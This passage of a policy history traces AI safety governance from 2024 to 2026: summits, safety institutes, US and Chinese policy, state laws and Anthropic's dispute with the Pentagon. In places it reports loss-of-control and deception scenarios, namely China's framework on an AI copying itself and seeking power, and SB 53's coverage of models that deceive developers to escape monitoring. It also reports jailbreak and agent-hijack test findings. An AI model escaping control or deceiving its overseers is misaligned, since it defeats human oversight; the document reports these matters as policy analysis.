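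Neither test produced an alarming result, so the tests don't show what a government would do with one. They do show that two governments were willing to pay for skilled, unglamorous work on catastrophic risk. The British institute survived the change of government in July 2024. In the United States, the security agencies were already involved. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, helped US AISI with o1's hacking tests, and experts from the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

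### Seoul: companies promise to set limits

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven companies that had made promises at the White House in July 2023, along with Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese developer Zhipu also agreed, which the UK government emphasised in its announcement.

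*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, opens by repeating the eight White House pledges almost item by item. It adds a promise that each company will publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

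A company that kept that last promise might lose a great deal of revenue, so the promise is much more demanding than anything in the White House pledges. But each company sets its own thresholds, with governments contributing only "as appropriate", so one that did not want to stop could set them high. A company may also change its approach as long as it publicly explains why.

Four more companies joined in February 2025: the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Of the 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework by December 2025, according to the research group METR. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that nine of the 12 frameworks include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. IBM and Samsung had published material that fell short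 of a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not published a framework, among them Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

Many of the companies that published frameworks were late or left things out. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which drew on the companies' own survey answers, found that only two of the five leading American developers had substantially implemented their frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade even though its framework included conditions for halting a release. Mistral, which came last, and China's DeepSeek, which never signed, also failed.

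Still, 12 published frameworks are more than one might expect from a voluntary commitment without penalties. The frameworks also gave legislators a model to copy. California, for example, has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). But the governments that collected the promises in Seoul took on no duty to check the frameworks, and they could not punish a company that missed the deadline. Yoshua Bengio said at the time that regulation would have to follow.

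In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In an annex, they said they wanted to link their safety institutes in an international network. For the network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B. They needed no company's permission because the model was open-weight, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters for anyone to run. Two of the benchmarks cover school mathematics and reading comprehension, which leading models had more or less mastered. NIST explained that the purpose was to learn how to run tests together rather than to discover anything new about the model.

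On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further and said they would try to agree on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shared thresholds would have fixed the main weakness in the companies' commitments. China had endorsed the vaguer declaration at Bletchley but did not join this statement. Beijing may not have wanted limits on its own companies, or it may not have wanted to accept limits drafted by Washington and its allies. Its 2023 complaint about "exclusive groups" fits the second explanation.

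### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), the clearest statement of how his administration connected safety with staying ahead in AI. It made US AISI the government's main contact with AI companies and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models that could.

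Biden also wanted classified tests, which a body that works in the open could not run. He gave the NSA 120 days to develop a quick way to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and told the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies would take part voluntarily. If US AISI concluded that a model could do serious harm to the public, it would tell the developer and recommend precautions.

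The same document was meant to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*, quote the administration's aim to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. Another stated aim was to keep the American "lead in AI". Biden ordered a working group to propose ways to speed up purchases while keeping "appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks". He also told officials to bring in skilled foreigners, make it easier to build data centres and power lines, and protect American AI from foreign spies.

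Pursuing a lead was therefore official policy before Donald Trump returned to office, and Biden's officials gave safety as one of the reasons. They argued that losing the lead would erode safety and democratic norms around the world, and that keeping it would help like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. This resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal of four months earlier, except that the public text contains no plan for using any of the lead to work on safety. It also does not specify how large a lead would be enough, or what test result would justify slowing down.

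The government set some limits on its own use of AI. Agencies had to test "high-impact" systems, train the people who used them and keep humans in charge, although an agency could waive these rules to protect a critical mission. A companion framework banned certain uses outright. CDO Magazine's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Advance US’ Leadership in AI* (2024) gives critical decisions about nuclear weapons and the unlawful suppression of free speech as examples. These rules matter more than most of what the administration did on safety, because they restrict the state itself. But some of them banned what was already illegal. Each agency would also judge its own systems, and US AISI had no role in checking the AI that the government bought for national security.

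Nearly all the deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so his successor would have to build the testing system he had ordered. Even the 90-day tasks were not due until 22 January, and US AISI's first annual report to the president was due in July.

### China: a warning about AI that seeks power

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on economic and political reform that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public safety that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase could refer to preventing loss of control of AI, to protecting political stability or to both. Even so, a call from the Central Committee carries far more weight within the Chinese state than a diplomat's speech, and it gave officials the Party's explicit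 approval to work on AI safety.

Two months later, a national standards committee published a more specific document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It discusses the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and describes a loss-of-control scenario. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the scenario: nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking external power, and so competing with humans for control. Regulators sharpened the scenario in a 2025 version.

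That is blunter than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it came from a body with no obvious reason to flatter foreign audiences. But the framework is guidance and did not bind any company. China's binding rules were still the content rules of 2023. Developers registered 238 generative AI systems under them in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which compares the process to licensing. The United States and Britain had no compulsory review of this kind, and their institutes published joint pre-release tests of only two models. But China's review did not cover catastrophic risk. One technical standard had at first mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and help with biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on it left them out.

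In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* both find these strongly similar to the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. Carnegie also reports that the Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and argues that the low Chinese turnout there did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. American and Chinese companies were now making similar promises, although their governments, which held talks on AI in May 2024, had made little progress towards an agreement on frontier models.

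The Chinese pledges are most similar to the Seoul text on testing and least similar on what happens if a test goes badly. The comparison below uses the main Chinese pledges on risk, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues.

| Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clause I: assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assess safety before models and services become public, and keep testing throughout a model's life | Nearly the same |
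| Opening pledge: red-team models, internally and externally, for severe and novel threats | Carry out security assessments, red-teaming and "alignment checks" | Nearly the same |
| Clause II: set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable | No such pledge among those quoted | Only the Seoul text asks companies to draw a line in advance |
| Clause III: explain how precautions will keep risks within the thresholds | Set up a system to manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix them promptly | Both require fixes, but the Chinese wording has no threshold to measure them against |
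| Clause IV: do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | No such pledge among those quoted | Only the Seoul text includes a promise to stop |

The remaining Seoul clauses, on investment, staffing and openness, are less demanding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt thresholds and tie safety measures to them, which would fill much of the gap. The gap may have mattered less in practice than it appears, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all signed the stronger Seoul text but none had published a framework by December 2025.

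In July 2025 the Chinese commitments gained five new signatories and a pledge to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they led to any changes.

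## 2025: the United States moves from safety to dominance

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. According to Counsel Stack, the revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, the 59th entry in a long list of Biden's decisions that Trump cancelled. Developers no longer had to report their largest training runs or the results of their safety tests to the government. xAI released Grok 3 a month later. By Epoch AI's estimate, it was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for reporting under Biden's order.

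Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance", and gives security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the reasons. The order mentions no danger from AI. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of dominance, and grant any available exemptions until they had finished.

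Biden had also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, and had cited safety as one reason. Under Trump, some safety measures survived, but only if they didn't hinder that goal. Trump told the White House budget office to rewrite its rules on how agencies use AI. The new version, issued in April 2025, cut many procedures but still required testing and human oversight for high-impact uses.

### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

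The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He set out four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and protecting workers. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

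About 60 governments, including China's, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes the statement as a pledge to take an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, with further aims on safety, sustainability and access for poorer countries.

The American government did not explain its decision, as Law Gazette noted. Before the summit closed, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned reports that the Americans had objected to the declaration's wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". That objection would fit the complaint in Order 14179 about "engineered social agendas", but this explanation remains a guess.

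Britain's official reason was almost the reverse. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated this in a letter to another peer in July and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that ministers could disagree with. The trade association UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British firms work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

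Refusing to sign a vague statement is weak evidence that a government doesn't care about safety, and the Paris text contained less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. Vance's speech is better evidence, because the Trump administration dropped even the language of safety, which it could have kept with almost no downside. But Vance was speaking to Europeans whose rules he wanted to weaken, so he had some reason to exaggerate. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, praised the speech mainly as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation.

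### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left shortly before the summit, and Reuters reported that none of the institute's staff would travel to Paris with Vance. The administration could easily have closed the institute if it had wanted nothing to do with AI safety.

On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new mandate differed from the old one mostly in the risks it covered and in what staff were to do abroad.

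| | US AISI at the end of 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in American models | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate AI development | "Demonstrable" risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Compare them with American models, and look for backdoors and covert foreign influence |
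| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes and run joint tests | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

The word "demonstrable" matters because loss of control is mostly a prediction about future systems. Testers can show that a model writes working malware, but it is much harder to show that a later model would escape its operators. An official could therefore ignore that possibility without violating the new mandate.

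The institute had few resources both before and after the change. In 2024 Congress had allowed it up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Britain had committed to its own institute, and Lutnick announced a new mandate but no new funding. Much of the daily work also stayed the same. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and in the summer of 2025 CAISI's testers found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

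CAISI's comparison of American models with those of China's DeepSeek, published that September, had a more political purpose but also addressed real safety concerns. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce department had an obvious interest in that result, but the tests concerned misuse, and CAISI might well have run them when it was still called a safety institute.

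The small testing body survived a change of party, under an administration that disliked the word "safety", and the part of its work that lasted was the part most useful to the security agencies.

### What is in the AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contained more than 100 policy directives, and officials expected to carry it out over the following six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders alongside it. They required agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, sped up data centre construction, and created a programme to export American AI.

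The document, The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), has the heading "Winning the Race" and opens by comparing AI to the space race. Its three pillars are:

- innovation, which includes removing regulation, supporting open-weight models and getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster;
- infrastructure, meaning data centres, electricity and American chip factories;
- diplomacy and security, which covers exports to allies, tighter controls on chips and opposition to Chinese influence in international bodies.

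America's AI Action Plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The idea of a race was already familiar in Washington. Rendall and colleagues point out that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most mental work as well as people). In 2025, for the first time, the government's stated purpose included little beyond winning the race.

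The detailed recommendations suggest that the administration had not abandoned safety, or at least not entirely, though someone who read only the introduction could easily conclude that it had.

One of the 30 topics is research on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means understanding why a model produces a particular output, control means keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness means resisting attempts to trick it. Trump's advisers acknowledged that technologists often can't explain what a frontier model does. They proposed a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The advocacy group ARI calls this research the heart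 of the Plan. That overstates its prominence, since it takes up less than a page, but researchers worried about loss of control had been asking for this kind of work for years.

The stated reason for the research is that unpredictable AI is hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake". The passage does not suggest that a model might act against its operators on a large scale. This omission may not matter much to the research itself, because a method that reveals what a model is really doing is useful whatever the reason for funding it. But it could affect what officials do with the results, since a government that wants reliable weapons might stop funding the work once the weapons are reliable enough.

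The advisers wanted CAISI to work with the companies to evaluate frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They also told agencies to prioritise hiring leading AI researchers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, listed this section first among the promising recommendations. Its rationale is that because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is one of the few places where a government has explained in writing how a lead helps with safety, in this case by giving early warning. The Plan does not suggest a pause.

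The document's firmest safety provision concerns biology. AI might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the genetic material, which commercial suppliers make to order. The advisers recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. They wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Hardly any of the document's other recommendations would require private bodies to act on safety.

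The Plan still leaves large gaps. It would not require developers to report test results, delay a release or meet a minimum standard. Developers still decide whether to publish a model's weights, even though nobody can recall them once they are out. Trump's advisers asked CAISI to search for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, whereas Biden had also wanted tests of whether American models could behave maliciously on their own. The administration therefore did not abandon safety on weapons and hacking, but it came close to doing so on loss of control.

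Officials followed through unevenly. Bullock had warned that the Plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out, and the Plan allocates no specific sum to any recommendation, including the interpretability programme. On biology, Trump had given his science office 90 days in May 2025 to replace Biden's rules on screening orders for genetic material, but the deadline passed in August without a replacement. Officials made more progress on testing. CAISI published the DeepSeek comparison within ten weeks of the Plan's release, and in June 2026 Trump ordered classified tests of frontier models' hacking ability. He gave the National Security Agency, not CAISI, the final decision on which models counted as dangerous.

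### The fight over state laws

With no federal rules on frontier models, the states began to write their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it appears, because many of the moratorium's opponents wanted to protect laws on child safety or musicians' control over their voices, and Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington.

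California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including their assessment of its catastrophic risks;
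- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally.

The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangers it covers include a model evading its developer's control, which had been absent from binding American law since Trump removed it eight months earlier. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

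New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Legislators had passed a stricter version in June, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul got that ban removed in negotiations and brought the text close to California's. The remaining differences include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

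California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that must comply in full. Neither state can block a release. But the companies now face penalties for breaking promises they made voluntarily in Seoul, and both states get information that the federal government stopped requiring in January 2025.

Trump tried to override state laws without Congress. In the order he signed on 11 December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he again linked American leadership in AI to security and to "dominance across many domains". This went further than the Action Plan, in which his advisers had promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. DWT (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, set out how the order would work:

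1. The attorney general would create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
2. The commerce department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refer them to the task force.
3. Two regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), would look for ways to override state rules under existing law.
4. Agencies would use federal grants, including some broadband money, as leverage.
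5. White House staff would draft a law for Congress that overrode conflicting state laws but spared some subjects, such as child safety.

DWT doubted that much of this would succeed. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the FCC regulates telecommunications, which may not include AI. The argument that a state law burdens commerce elsewhere would depend on technical facts, such as whether a developer can follow California's rules for Californians alone. A company can't train a separate frontier model for each state, which helps the federal case. But DWT thought that duties to test models and document risks might be easier to defend than rules about what a model may say. SB 53 consists mostly of such duties.

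The order has so far changed less than its supporters hoped. The FTC missed its 90-day deadline by nearly four months and then published only a draft statement for comment. Colorado did weaken its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the justice department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But that law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not frontier risks. California became bolder, and in November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced.

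Only Congress can settle the matter, and it had not passed a law by the end of November 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A House draft in June paired new duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with bipartisan support. The bill's requirements would vary with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September the House had not voted on it or on any of the other AI bills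 that committees had approved that summer.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas overlap heavily with the California and New York laws. But California's SB 53 does not require independent audits, so a federal law that replaced it could be stricter. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, proposed in November that it set only a minimum, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She may succeed, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trump could still veto the bill.

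### Would safety rules have cost the lead?

The case for the shift is that American rules bind only companies within American reach. A rule that slows those companies but not Chinese ones shrinks the American lead, and a smaller lead leaves less room for caution later, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Such a rule also means that the rest of the world runs on Chinese models sooner, and CAISI's jailbreak results suggest that those were much easier to misuse. A lead also gives American officials the first look at new dangers, and time to prepare defences before a rival or a criminal has the same tools. On this view, removing regulation protects people, and the state that slows down first takes the risk. The Plan also quotes Vance's argument that onerous regulation would favour incumbents, who can afford it.

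This is a serious argument, and Biden's officials accepted a good part of it. It is much stronger against a licensing system than against the rules Trump removed or attacked. Biden's order required reports, and SB 53 requires published plans and more reports from companies with revenues above $500 million. It is hard to see how either could have shortened the United States' lead by more than a few days, so revoking the order and attacking SB 53 can't have helped much. Fifty different state laws would be a heavier burden, but a federal law with the same duties would solve that problem, and the administration spent 2025 trying to remove state rules without proposing such a law.

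Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself and identify three risks. First, the United States might lose. Second, trying to win might start a war. A state that expected its rival's AI to find its submarines and mobile missiles could fear for its nuclear deterrent and become quick to fire in a crisis. That fear would be dangerous even if it were mistaken, and mistakes are likely because AI is harder to count than missiles or planes. Third, both sides might cut corners on safety until neither could control what it had built, and it would then matter little who had been ahead. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to put safety first, both alone and with others.

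The word "dominance" makes the second of these dangers worse. Trump's advisers may have written it for American voters, but Chinese officials could read it too, and a public promise of unchallenged dominance gives a follower good reason to fear losing. According to the race model, that fear also leaves the United States less room for caution.

The claim that a lead is a safety asset also depends on somebody eventually using it for safety. In 2025 the administration used it for nothing more demanding than early warning, through CAISI's tests. It did not say how large a lead would be enough or what test result would justify slowing down. Biden's memorandum left out the same things, so the omission is not specific to one party. By June 2026, when models had become much better at hacking, Trump was asking companies to let the government examine the most capable ones before release, although his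 order explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement (Pillsbury, 2026).

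## Defence contracts with frontier AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using them to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. In November 2024 Anthropic began offering its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, which sells data analysis software to many armed forces. A month later OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

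Google moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

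These limits were all voluntary, and the companies dropped them without a government order. But Biden and then Trump had made defence work more attractive by pushing agencies to adopt AI faster.

### The agreements of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. It wanted prototypes, including AI agents, for combat and office work. Anthropic's agreement was for two years.

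Spending the full $200 million would come to $100 million a year, ten times what Congress had allowed US AISI in 2024. The real gap was probably smaller, because the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Equipping an organisation of about three million people also costs more than testing a few models.

OpenAI said the Pentagon would have to follow its usage policies. Anthropic's terms are better documented because they later became the subject of two court cases. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them in the August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values, running monitors that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version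 for national security agencies, the monitor only records risk scores and cannot interrupt the model. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

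The Pentagon accepted these terms for well over a year. During that time, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which had just begun to call itself the Department of War, discussed adding Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

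In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

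A Pentagon spokesman said publicly that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted the department, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

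Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government keep the company's products out of government work on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rules, to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

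Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Hegseth was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

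Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that they were "very close".

Anthropic stood to lose much more from the designation than from the end of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Hegseth tried to cut the company off from customers across the economy, although he could have ended the agreement and bought from a rival, a switch Amodei had offered to make easy.

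### OpenAI's classified contract

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The weapons clause that OpenAI published is narrower. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it mostly repeats existing limits. OpenAI said the contract locked in those laws and policies as they stood at the time.

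Critics also thought the surveillance terms were weak. Within days OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would control its own safety filters, and that its engineers would stay involved. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

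If OpenAI's account is accurate, fear of a supplier's veto does not easily explain the Pentagon's decision. A filter that a supplier controls can stop a model in the middle of a task, whereas Anthropic's usage policy could not stop a model at all. But OpenAI accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, which Hegseth had said was essential.

The Pentagon then began to replace Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

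Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding software flaws. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

### Two statutes and two courts

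Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The laws look similar, but the differences in their wording mattered.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Subvert" a national security system | "Manipulate" an information technology product |
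| What officials may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that rely on it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

The early decisions also conflicted. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals judges refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the armed forces' supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the Pentagon reviewed and upheld the designation under the second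 law (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

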